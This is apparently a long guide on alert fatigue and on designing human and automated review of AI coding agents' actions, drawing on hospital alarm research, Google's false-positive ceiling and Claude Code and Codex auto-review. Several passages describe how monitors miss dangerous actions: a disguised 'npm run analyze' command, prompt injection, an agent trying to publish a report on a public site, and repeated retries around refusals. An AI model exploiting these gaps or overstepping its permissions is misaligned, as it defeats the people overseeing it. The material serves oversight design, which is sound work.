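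Afua Kunadu, the physician who presented the results, thought that staff were still conditioned to treat alarms as unimportant and that undoing this might take years. She may be right, but the drop from 60% to 12% could have other explanations. The hospital measured both figures after the settings changed, so the first may reflect extra effort after the training that later wore off. The sample may also have been tiny. According to Medical Xpress' *You rang?* (2017), the hospital collected its data in 20-minute intervals. At 1.3 alarms per patient per hour, a full unit of 20 patients would produce about nine alarms per interval, so the percentages mean little unless there were many intervals. The press release's conclusion that response time did not improve is safer.

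Neither account gives the share of the remaining alarms that needed action. If most were still needless, as staff had learned to expect, they had little reason to change their habits. A unit that goes from 100 alarms to 30, with one real emergency in each case, has far fewer interruptions, but 29 of the 30 alarms still need no response.

Other projects show that hospitals can reduce alarms, but provide less evidence about how staff respond afterwards. *Effect of Nursing Interventions on Physiologic Monitor Alarm Rates* (Mammone, 2014) reports a randomised trial in two intensive care units. Lowering the limit for the oxygen alarm and lengthening the delay before it sounded led to fewer oxygen alarms, but better electrodes and daily skin preparation did not reduce heart-rhythm alarms. The trial measured alarm rates, not how staff responded to the alarms.

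Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, evaluated software that prompts a nurse to reconsider a patient's alarm limits after the nurse has repeatedly silenced the same alarm. The targeted alarms fell by just 4.7%, yet fewer nurses reported having seen someone ignore an important alarm. Such a small reduction seems unlikely to have changed much on its own. The nurses may have valued the control the software gave them, or answered more favourably because they knew about it. Philips, which makes the software, employed at least one of the researchers.

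Where researchers did time responses, the results are hard to interpret. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (2025) compared response times in two intensive care units before and after a programme for nurses. The mean rose from 1.8 to 2.3 seconds in the children's unit, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the adult unit it rose from 3.2 to 4.7 seconds, which was significant on one statistical test but not on another. However, this analysis excluded responses longer than 20 seconds as outliers, and in Bonafide and colleagues' ward the difference was in the slowest responses.

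The most encouraging result comes from a study that gave nurses a manual on managing alarms, *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021). Nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before receiving the manual and 46.9% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting the patient's signs, and then dealing with the cause or telling a doctor. This was another before-and-after comparison, and nurses still responded ineffectively to more than half of the alarms, for example by silencing them without investigating.

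Reducing alarms also carries risk. Paine and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which staff lowered the oxygen alarm limit from 90% to 85%. The lower limit produced 61% fewer alarms, but 6% of patients had more than a minute of genuinely low oxygen, compared with 2% under the usual limit. Raising the threshold on an agent's monitor similarly cuts the number of flags but lets more dangerous actions run unreviewed.

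The number of alarms may still do harm. Paine and colleagues called the evidence for alarm fatigue "emerging", and ten years later it is still mostly observational. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, and 30 of them reported mainly negative effects, including staff ignoring alarms or deliberately disabling them. But the failed reductions suggest that people respond to what they have learned about alarms as well as to how many they hear. Dividing a queue of flags among more reviewers gives each person fewer flags but doesn't change the precision. In the worked example, about one flag in 280 would still be dangerous.

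### Repeated warnings are worse than varied ones

A limit on the total counts all flags equally, although a tenth identical request probably harms attention more than a tenth new one. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the effects of repeated and new alerts, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians' software showed them 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

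The researchers compared two explanations for why clinicians dismiss so many reminders. The first is overload, meaning that clinicians have too much information to sort through and too little time. If so, those who got more reminders per visit, or more uninformative ones, would accept fewer. The second is desensitisation, meaning that a reminder loses its effect with repetition. If so, acceptance of a new reminder would peak when it was introduced and then decline.

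The results favoured overload as the explanation. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that the clinician would accept any given one. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats (the same reminder for the same patient in the same year) was associated with a 10% lower chance. The statistical model included both factors, so repetition was linked to lower acceptance even among clinicians who received the same number of reminders. The number of patients or visits per year made no difference. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one of six new reminders, which was for flu vaccination, and the patients it flagged late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere.

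Let $p$ be the chance that a clinician accepts a reminder when it is the only one in a visit. If the first of these figures held for a single clinician, they would accept an average of $n \times 0.7^{\,n-1} \times p$ reminders in a visit with $n$ reminders.

| Reminders per visit | Chance of accepting each | Reminders accepted per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $p$ | $p$ |
| 2 | $0.70p$ | $1.40p$ |
| 3 | $0.49p$ | $1.47p$ |
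| 4 | $0.34p$ | $1.37p$ |
| 5 | $0.24p$ | $1.20p$ |

The total peaks at three reminders and then falls. The typical clinician in the study received 3.2, so an extra reminder would not have raised the total. This pattern could arise without fatigue, since a doctor with a fifteen-minute appointment can perhaps act on only one or two suggestions, however many the screen shows. Extra flags similarly leave a reviewer less time for the existing ones.

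Ancker and colleagues' study was observational, so the clinicians who received many repeats may have differed from the others in other ways. The study also measured how often clinicians accepted reminders, and a clinician who dismisses one may well be right, especially if it is a repeat. Clinicians who dismissed the first instance of a reminder dismissed later ones 87.9% of the time, and for drug warnings the figure was 99.9%. This could reflect inattention or a consistent opinion.

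Other studies that Ancker and colleagues discuss had mixed results. In one, doctors' response rate to prompts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks, which looks like desensitisation. In a trial that sent public health messages by email, fax or text, each extra message per week was associated with 41% lower odds of remembering what a message said. But an influential review found no relation across studies between the number of drug alerts and the share that clinicians dismissed.

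If people do become desensitised, changing how a warning looks might slow the process. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance and colleagues (2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to measure attention to computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and partly recovered between days, but it fell much less when the warnings' appearance kept changing. In a three-week field experiment with permission warnings on phones, people who saw varied warnings also kept heeding them more than people who saw the standard ones.

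A review tool could easily use the same technique, for example by changing the layout or highlighting a different part of the command. This would mostly help reviewers who have stopped looking, and would do little for someone who reads `npm run analyze` but doesn't realise that the script behind it sends data elsewhere. Constant changes could also make it harder to find the one line that matters, so the tool should probably keep important details in a fixed place. Changing the display wouldn't reduce the reading time either, since 500 flags would still take more than four hours to read.

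Timing may matter as much as appearance. A doctor in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described opening a patient's chart for one purpose and dismissing an alert about something else. Some of the doctors felt less fatigue from alerts they considered useless, because they had stopped relying on them. So reviewers who report no fatigue may be coping well, or they may have stopped relying on the flags.

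### What a model of a tiring reviewer adds

All of this suggests that at some point an extra flag does more harm than good. Turan's simulation from June 2026 shows how such a point can arise. Let $C$ be the reviewer's capacity and $\ell$ the number of flags they have reviewed so far. The chance that they stop a dangerous action is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

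A reviewer with a capacity of 25 flags is 35 over capacity at the 60th flag, so their reliability has fallen by $35 \times 0.02 = 0.7$, to 0.3.

Turan applied this to 125 agent actions that the monitor had already scored for risk. A dangerous action could get through if the monitor let it run without review or if the reviewer missed it. Turan then varied the threshold to find what share of actions should go to the reviewer.

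| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, with a capacity of 25, sending everything to the reviewer lets through 57% of the dangerous actions, and sending only 64% lets through 42%. This pattern follows from the assumption that the reviewer becomes less reliable with each flag. Any simulation that assumes a steep enough decline will show that too many flags make things worse, as Turan acknowledges.

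The percentages don't carry over to ordinary work. Turan chose mostly hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions counted as dangerous, so withholding almost any flag risked missing a dangerous action. In the worked example, almost all flagged actions are harmless. There, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who received all 500 flags would have an average reliability of 27% and would stop about 0.5 of the 1.8 dangerous actions among them. If a stricter threshold cut the total to 100 flags and the dangerous actions among them to 1.5, the monitor would miss more, but the reviewer's average reliability would rise to 56% and they would stop about 0.8 dangerous actions.

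It is also optimistic to assume that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. Turan notes that real reviewers err from the start, and Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. When accuracy starts that low, rest can't improve it much, and better information in each prompt may help more than a limit on flags.

The order of review also matters under the formula. Extra flags are harmful in the simulation because the reviewer spends attention on harmless ones before reaching a dangerous one. If the reviewer worked from the highest risk score to the lowest, lowering the threshold would only add flags to the end of the queue. The earlier flags would be reviewed as reliably as before, and each dangerous action among the added ones would have a 20% chance of being stopped instead of none. Sending more flags in order of risk therefore never makes things worse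 under this formula, but the formula ignores that real people may skim everything when they see a long queue. Sorting is still an easy improvement for reviews that happen after the action. An approval gate can't use it because flags arrive as the agent works.

### How to set a daily limit from test results

A team can replace Turan's assumed curve with a measured one by recording where in the day's flags each planted test appears. The example below uses invented results for one reviewer with 500 flags a day. At one test per hundred flags, each row gains one test a day, so it takes 42 working days to collect about the number needed to tell a 60% catch rate from a 30% one.

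| Position in the day's flags | Tests | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| 101–200 | 42 | 24 | 57% |
| 201–300 | 42 | 17 | 40% |
| 301–400 | 42 | 12 | 29% |
| 401–500 | 42 | 11 | 26% |

The limit depends on what would otherwise happen to the flags, so the table alone doesn't determine it. The reviewer still catches something in the last row, so reading those flags is better than letting the actions run unseen. But if a colleague could review them with a 60% catch rate, the first reviewer should stop well before their own rate drops to 26%. A team that needs a catch rate of at least 50% would set the limit at about 200 flags. That number is rough because each row has only 42 tests, and the 95% confidence interval for the second row runs from about 42% to 71%.

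Dividing the 500 flags among three people would give each of them about 167, well under the limit. If all three performed like the first reviewer, they would catch about 59% of the dangerous actions flagged, compared with 42% for one person reading all 500. Because the monitor flags 90% of dangerous actions, the three reviewers would stop 53% of all dangerous actions instead of 38%, or about six more a month. Total reading time would stay the same, so the main drawback is interrupting three people instead of one.

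Imposing the limit without adding reviewers could let more dangerous actions through. If one person read the first 200 of 500 flags and the other 300 actions went ahead unreviewed, the process would stop $0.90 \times 0.40 \times 0.58$, or 21%, of dangerous actions, far fewer than the overloaded reviewer did. So the team has to decide in advance how to handle flags over the limit. Another person can review them, the agent can wait, or the tool can refuse the actions. For reviews after the fact, the remaining flags can carry over to the next day in order of risk, provided that the backlog doesn't keep growing.

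The reviewer also sees later flags later in the day, so a falling catch rate may reflect late hours more than the number of flags. The hospital studies left this uncertainty open, but a team can resolve it by experiment. On randomly chosen days, it can give the reviewer 200 flags instead of 500, spread over the same hours. If the catch rate late in the day is just as low on the light days, the reviewer needs shorter shifts or breaks more than a smaller queue. If the catch rate is higher on light days even for the first hundred flags, reviewers are probably hurrying on full days because they know how many flags are coming, and a limit would help more than the table suggests. The team should also compare how often the reviewer wrongly blocks harmless actions, in case people are just more suspicious on light days.

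Limits should differ between people where there is enough data. In the clinics Ancker and colleagues studied, nurse practitioners accepted drug warnings about four times as often as physicians did, so colleagues using the same software can respond very differently. Few reviewers will see enough tests to justify an individual limit, so a team can start with a limit based on everyone's pooled results and lower it for anyone whose results are clearly worse.

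A team should also check where its flags come from before it adds reviewers. In Bonafide and colleagues' 40 sessions, a single patient produced 1,430 of the 5,070 alarms. One badly configured agent could similarly fill a review queue, and correcting its settings would be cheaper than hiring someone to review its flags. A tool can also often group repeated flags so that the reviewer decides on them once, as long as the actions are the same.

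Developers who approve their own agent's actions usually have no colleague to review the extra flags. Once they reach their limit, they have to stop work or give the agent tasks that trigger fewer prompts, unless the monitor can be made to flag fewer harmless actions.

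## Set a ceiling on false positives

A fixed ceiling on false positives makes it routine to decide when a monitor flags too many harmless actions. In the best-known example, Google requires the author of a code analyser to improve it if developers find 10% or more of its reports useless, and may switch it off in the meantime. The rule works well for common programming mistakes, but for dangers as rare as those in the worked example, it would allow only about one false flag every five days. A team that reviews agents therefore needs a different ceiling for its most serious flags.

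### Google's 10% rule

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes how the rule works in Tricorder, the platform that runs many of Google's analysers. Before new code joins Google's codebase, a colleague reviews it, and Tricorder posts its findings as comments in that review. A finding is an *effective false positive* if the developer took no positive action after seeing it. This includes a correct finding that the developer doesn't understand and so ignores. A mistaken finding doesn't count as one if it prompts someone to make the code clearer.

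Google allows up to 10% of findings in code review to be effective false positives. For a monitor, the same ceiling would mean a precision of at least 90%, with precision measured as the share of flags that are useful rather than the share that identify dangerous actions.

Google sets the ceiling at zero for compiler errors, because a false positive would stop a developer from building a correct program. It also avoids compiler warnings, because it repeatedly found that developers ignored them, so any check that doesn't break the build appears in code review.

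An approval gate also stops work, so by Google's reasoning it should have a stricter ceiling on false positives than a review afterwards. But Google can often fix a missed fault easily by releasing a new version to its own servers. A new release can't restore the only copy of a file after an agent deletes it, which is a reason to tolerate more false flags at a gate.

Google measures usefulness with buttons beside each finding. A reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask the author to deal with it, and the author can apply a suggested fix automatically. Either of them can click "Not useful" and report the problem to the team that owns the analyser. In 2015, Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, in *Tricorder*, gave this formula:

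$$\text{not-useful rate} = \frac{\text{Not useful}}{\text{Not useful} + \text{Please fix} + \text{Apply fix}}$$

Google put an analyser on probation if its rate reached 10%, and could switch it off immediately if the rate exceeded 25%. Google usually worked with the author first. By 2018 it had disabled analysers several times while their authors revised the noisiest checks, but had rarely needed to disable one permanently.

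In January 2018, Tricorder analysed about 50,000 code changes a day. Each day, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times, authors applied about 3,000 automatic fixes, and "Not useful" received 250 clicks. The formula gives a not-useful rate of about 3%, or just under 5% without the automatic fixes. Google puts the platform's overall effective false-positive rate at just below 5%, so it probably calculated that figure from the clicks alone.

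However, the formula leaves out findings that nobody clicks. Suppose developers see 1,000 findings, click "Please fix" on 90 and "Not useful" on 10, and ignore the rest. The not-useful rate is 10%, but by the definition 91% of the findings are effective false positives. In the 2015 figures, Tricorder averaged 93,000 findings a day, which drew 716 "Please fix" clicks and 48 "Not useful" clicks. Most of the others were on unchanged lines, which the review hid by default, and Google couldn't measure how many findings developers saw. The clicks can also make an analyser look worse than it is, because many developers fix a problem before a reviewer can click.

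Reviewers answer every flag at an approval gate, but an approval doesn't show whether the flag was worth raising. A review tool could add a button for "approve, and don't flag this kind of action", as long as pressing it sends a complaint to the monitor's owner and doesn't immediately change what the monitor flags.

### Where the 10% comes from

Sadowski and colleagues say in a footnote that the first author chose the 10% figure "somewhat arbitrarily". They add that it seems to suit developers and matches the cutoff at other companies. They don't report trying other values, so the evidence for 10% is that Google's developers have been content with it. Google also had reason to be strict, because useless findings had contributed to the failure of an earlier attempt to show analysis results in code review.

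Coverity, which sells a static analyser, based a looser limit on its experience with customers. In 2010 it said it aimed for below 20% false positives on established checks, though the 2015 Tricorder paper gives it as an example of a platform with the same 10% cutoff. Coverity found that rates above about 30% easily led customers to ignore the tool, and real bugs got lost among the false ones. Customers then dismissed complicated but correct reports as false, which lowered their trust further.

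Coverity saw this happen even when the reports were correct. One programmer wrongly insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one position past the end of an array. Coverity dropped some checks because too few customers understood the results. For many years, these included checks for errors between parts of a program that run at the same time. Its evidence comes from commercial experience, not an experiment, and a company that needs to win over customers in a short trial has more reason to fear an embarrassing false report than a missed bug.

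Early reports mattered most. If roughly the first three were false, people tended to dismiss the whole tool. If 30% of reports are false, about 3% of new users would get three false reports first by chance. In the worked example, where 99.6% of flags are false, 99% of new reviewers would. A team introducing a monitor could start with its most reliable rules and add others after reviewers have seen some flags that mattered.

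### Repair a noisy check before removing it

Many reported false positives are correct alerts with unclear messages. In 2014, Google introduced a Java check for calls that passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, a developer reported that the check was wrong, and each time it was right. The function accepted only the placeholder `%s`, and the developers were using others. The team changed the message to say so, and the reports stopped. For another analyser, Sadowski and colleagues traced 75% of the bug reports to misread messages.

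Google calculates the rate for each analyser separately, because one noisy analyser hardly affects the total. In 2014, the rate for the whole platform was typically about 5%, and removing every analyser on probation only lowered it to just under 4%. The rate for one analyser, which checked code documentation, had fallen below 10% when a new bug caused a sharp rise in "Not useful" clicks. The analyser's author used the click records to find the bug. A team can also calculate a separate rate for each of a monitor's rules. If a language model assigns the risk scores and there are no separate rules, the team can group flags by kind of action, such as file deletions or network requests.

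Letting each reviewer mute flags would hide these problems. Google's review tool once let each developer filter out findings from particular analysers. After Google removed the filters, complaints revealed that the C++ checker was also running on files in another language, Objective-C, and producing nonsense. Objective-C developers had been hiding its results.

Google also tests analysers on existing code before launch and checks a sample of the findings by hand. A team could test a new monitor rule on old agent logs in the same way, but the sample has to be fairly large. If 10 of 100 sampled flags are useless, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 5% to 18%, so the team still doesn't know whether the rule meets a 10% ceiling.

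### What false alarms do to people

Laboratory experiments support Coverity's view that people respond less to unreliable warnings. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students worked on a demanding task while being interrupted by alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they responded to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest responded to almost all of the alarms or almost none.

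Matching works badly if people can't tell which alarms are true. In the worked example, about two of the 500 daily flags are dangerous, so a reviewer who matched the flags' precision would block about two a day. A reviewer who chose those two at random would almost never pick the dangerous ones. However, this example extrapolates far beyond the reliabilities that Bliss and colleagues tested, and a real reviewer can read the command before deciding.

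Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether false alarms do more harm than missed failures. They had 32 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a key. One group had no alarm, and the other three each had a different kind. The table covers the 80 trials after practice. Its last column is a standard measure of how well students told failures from normal readings, and higher is better.

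| Alarm | Real failures it caught, of 40 | False alarms | Average response time (seconds) | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 1.91 | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 0.88 | 2.61 |

Students whose alarm often sounded falsely did worse than students with no alarm, even though their alarm caught every failure and 56% of its warnings were true. They agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so they hadn't stopped listening. They were slower, probably because they checked the gauge each time, and they still accepted 35% of the false alarms. They also steered less accurately than the group with the perfect alarm, even in trials where their own alarm stayed silent. The researchers suggest that frequent false alarms may make people distrust an alarm both when it sounds and when it stays silent.

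Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms were more damaging than misses. Each group had only about eight students, and the result doesn't apply directly to agents. The students could still see the gauge when the alarm missed a failure, but an action that a monitor doesn't flag usually runs without anyone looking at it. Misses are therefore likely to do more harm in agent review than they did in the experiment.

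Air traffic controllers with a similarly unreliable alarm showed no such harm. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records from five control facilities around 497 alerts warning that aircraft were getting too close to each other. Of these alerts, 47% were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late, and aircraft there did not come too close more often. With only five facilities to compare, the study could have missed a modest effect.

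A good explanation for the difference is that the controllers were already watching the aircraft and often acted before the alert sounded, so the alert was only a backup. A developer who follows one agent closely may be in a similar position, but a reviewer who sees only the flagged actions of twenty agents is not, because each flag may be their first sight of what that agent is doing. Showing that reviewer the agent's task and recent actions would bring their situation closer to the controllers'.

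Other air traffic alerts are less reliable than the ones in this study. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings for aircraft travelling between airports were nuisances. The estimate was based partly on whether controllers responded, much as Google counts findings that nobody acts on as false positives. In one West African airspace, experts judged that 313 of the 315 conflict alerts recorded over 11 months were false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). The reassuring result from the five facilities is therefore weak evidence about a monitor whose flags are 99.6% false.

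### Why rare dangers break the 10% rule

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, point out that even a very sensitive detector with a very strict threshold often gives mostly false warnings. The formula for precision shows how strict a monitor would have to be. With base rate $b$, sensitivity $s$ and a required precision $P$, the highest acceptable false-positive rate is

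$$f = \frac{b \times s}{1-b} \times \frac{1-P}{P}$$

In the worked example, 1 action in 5,000 is dangerous and the monitor flags 90% of those. For a precision of 90%, $f$ can be at most $0.00018 \times 0.111$, or about 0.00002, which means the monitor could flag only 1 in 50,000 harmless actions. The table shows what other ceilings would allow for the same 10,000 actions a day.

| Share of flags that may be false | Highest false-positive rate | False flags per day | All flags per day |
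|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Google's ceiling) | 0.002% | 0.2 | 2 |
| 20% (Coverity's target) | 0.0045% | 0.45 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 0.018% | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 0.16% | 16 | 18 |
| 99% | 1.8% | 178 | 180 |

A monitor with a 5% false-positive rate would need a rate 2,500 times lower to meet Google's ceiling of 1 in 50,000. To be 95% confident that the monitor was below that ceiling, a team would have to run it on about 150,000 harmless actions, or 15 days of the agents' work, without a single false flag.

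Google can stay within its 10% ceiling because it chooses which mistakes to look for. Its analysers are mostly simple, and it requires each warning to occur noticeably often. It can drop a check that exceeds the ceiling and accept that some bugs will get through. But a team monitoring AI agents can't reasonably stop looking for leaked passwords because its monitor is bad at recognising them.

Raising the monitor's threshold until it meets the ceiling may not help either. Suppose the strict setting lowers sensitivity from 90% to 30%. Even perfect reviewers could then stop only 30% of dangerous actions. The old setting would stop more than that if reviewers caught over a third of the dangerous actions they saw. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%, which would stop about 12% of all dangerous actions at the old setting, so a team with similar reviewers might do better with the strict one. But those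 reviewers would have to catch at least 41% of the dangerous actions they saw once nearly every flag was real, and the team can't assume they would, given the hospital results.

### Count flags that change a decision

A 10% ceiling is more realistic if the team counts a flag as useful whenever it changes what the reviewer does. For example, a reviewer who sees `git reset --hard` might tell the agent to save the current work first, which is a sensible precaution even if the command was harmless. Flags could also count as useful if they reveal that the agent has misunderstood the task, which was the most common reason for intervening in Wu and colleagues' survey.

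If reviewers would want to change 1 action in 100 and the monitor flags 90% of those, it could also flag about 1 in 1,000 of the remaining actions and keep useless flags to 10% of all flags. That limit is fifty times looser than the one for dangerous actions alone. In a day of 10,000 actions, the monitor would raise about 100 flags, of which 90 would be useful.

Current permission prompts are far above this ceiling. Claude Code's users approve 97% of them, so nearly all would be effective false positives unless many users take some precaution before approving. Under its rule, Google would immediately put such a check on probation.

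But a dangerous action that someone approves by mistake also counts as an effective false positive. Most players of the browser game approved the disguised `npm run analyze` command, so a team that applied Google's rule mechanically might switch off the check that flagged it. Before removing a check, the team should plant test actions that pose the danger it is meant to catch. If reviewers approve those too, the prompt probably needs a clearer explanation, as Google's text-formatting check did.

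### Allow more false flags for severe harms

Facebook sets its tolerance for false positives by the harm involved, accepting more for problems that could affect security or people's privacy than for matters of style. Its security analyser, Zoncolan, routes findings by how reliable they are. The most reliable kinds appear as comments on a developer's code change. Less certain ones go to a security engineer on call, who has limited time and decides whether to block the change. The rest go into a full list that security engineers search when they review a project.

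By 2019, Facebook had enabled only about a third of Zoncolan's categories for checks on new code changes. Over six months, those checks led to fixes for 211 severe problems, and the full list led to 122 more. A strict false-positive ceiling on every finding would probably have prevented many of those 122 fixes. Google similarly shows results from some noisier analysers in an optional view for dedicated clean-up teams. But people acted on about 80% of Zoncolan's findings, so Facebook's experience doesn't show that specialists stay attentive when 99% of flags are false.

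How much noise is worth accepting depends on the cost of checking a flag and the damage it could prevent. If false flags did no harm beyond the time they take, a flag would be worth checking when

$$\text{precision} \times \text{catch rate} \times \text{damage prevented} > \text{cost of checking}$$

At $60 an hour, thirty seconds of a reviewer's time costs 50 cents. With a precision of 0.36% and a catch rate of 60%, a flag is worth checking if the danger would cause more than about $230 of damage. A leaked customer database would cost far more, while an unwanted change to a test file would usually cost less. The break-even point is higher in practice because each false flag may also make the reviewer less careful with the next one.

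For severe harms, a limit on the number of flags is more practical than a limit on the share that are false. If dangerous actions occur only once a month, a team would need years to measure a rule's precision but only a day to count its flags. In the worked example, a monitor with 99% false flags would produce about 180 flags a day, which would take an hour and a half to read. That would fit within the daily limit of 200 in the earlier example, though the team would still have to measure whether reviewers catch the two dangerous actions among them.

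### Give each level of severity its own response

Sorting flags by severity could keep reviewers from overlooking the important ones among the rest. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals whose prescribing software used the same service to detect dangerous drug combinations. One hospital displayed alerts differently according to severity, and the other displayed them all the same way. The study covered 71,350 alerts from a year of prescribing.

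| | Alerts sorted by severity | All alerts alike |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe alerts accepted | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |

The hospital with sorted alerts used hard stops, which prevent the doctor from simply continuing, for the most severe ones, so the 100% acceptance rate doesn't measure attention. The moderately severe alerts are better evidence, and their acceptance rate was still almost three times as high. But the hospitals may have differed in other ways, and accepting an alert isn't always the right decision.

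Removing the less severe alerts had a much smaller effect at a hospital in Baltimore. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compared the five months before and after the change. Among orders that produced a single alert, the number of drug-interaction alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461, and the share that staff accepted rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. That share could have risen without anyone paying more attention, because removing the intermediate alerts would have produced the same figures if staff had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones. Staff became no more likely to accept alerts about duplicate prescriptions, and they accepted slightly fewer about allergies.

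A severity label doesn't guarantee a response either. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts labelled "very severe". Many of the overrides were probably reasonable, since pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of those they reviewed. One combination of blood-thinning drugs accounted for about half of the alerts, so correcting the rule for that combination might have helped more than adding another warning colour.

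Google removed severity ratings from Tricorder because they had encouraged developers to filter results, so colleagues saw different results for the same code. It still reports some problems as compiler errors, which stop work, and others as review comments, which don't. This fits the hospital results, where the clearest effect came from alerts that doctors couldn't click past.

For agents, the tool can block actions that have almost no legitimate use, such as deleting everything on the computer. Nobody reviews these blocks in advance, so they need a false-positive rate close to zero, as compiler errors do. Actions that could cause severe harm but are often legitimate can go to an approval gate with a daily limit on flags. For less serious flags, such as those for unnecessary changes to files, later review and a 10% ceiling on useless flags are enough. A team should also use planted tests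 to check how actions are sorted into these groups, because a dangerous command can be disguised as a minor one.

The severe but uncertain flags remain the hardest to handle. Facebook can pass them to security engineers, but most teams that use agents have no specialist on call, so they would need another way to examine these flags before a person sees them.

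## Let an automated reviewer settle the routine cases

When no specialist is on call, uncertain flags can go to an automated reviewer, a model that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. Anthropic and OpenAI each released one for their coding agents in spring 2026, and in August Anthropic made its version the default on its individual and team plans. With these reviewers, people have very few prompts to answer, and in Anthropic's test the reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. But when a reviewer wrongly approves an action, nobody sees the mistake, so a team that relies on one also has to check a sample of its approvals.

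### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic calls its version auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, each action goes through a fixed series of steps, and the first step that applies decides the outcome.

1. Stored rules come first. They can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt, although auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
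2. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, apart from a few protected locations such as its own settings.
3. Everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to the automated reviewer.
4. If the automated reviewer blocks the action, the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way to do the task.

The automated reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's standing instructions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that leaving these out stops the agent from arguing for a bad action and keeps out hostile instructions planted in a file or web page (prompt injection). The reviewer also did worse on real cases of overreach when Anthropic included the explanations and output.

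However, the automated reviewer lacks some facts. If an agent tries to delete "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. Claude Code supplies one such missing fact by checking for unsaved changes before a command like `git reset --hard` and giving the reviewer the result.

The reviewer also has to judge what the user has authorised. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

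In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, the review had two stages. The model first gave a yes-or-no verdict, under instructions to block when in doubt. It reviewed the same material again, and reasoned about it before deciding, only if the first verdict was to block. Most actions passed the first stage, so few needed the slower second stage.

After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user about the next action. If nobody is there to ask, the action doesn't run and the agent carries on. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so an agent would need to attempt about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 wrong blocks. Three wrong blocks in a row would almost never happen by chance. Three blocks in a row usually mean that the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems, according to Anthropic, but they could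 also come from an agent that keeps trying to get around a refusal.

Repeated attempts are risky because each one gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. In Anthropic's test on real cases of overreach, the reviewer missed 17%. If every attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent would succeed within three attempts 43% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since a reviewer that has blocked an action once tends to block similar ones.

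### How Codex Auto-review decides

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but can't use the network by default. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that when an action needs to go beyond those limits, Codex sends the request to a second agent, along with a condensed record of the session. Unlike Claude Code's reviewer, this one also receives the output of earlier commands, and it can look up missing facts in files. It therefore has more information to judge the request, but planted instructions are also more likely to reach it.

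If the reviewer denies the request, it gives a reason. Codex must then either find a safer approach or stop and ask the user. Its instructions forbid it to reach the same result by a workaround. Codex stops work on the user's current request after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry, but the retry still goes through the reviewer, which can refuse again.

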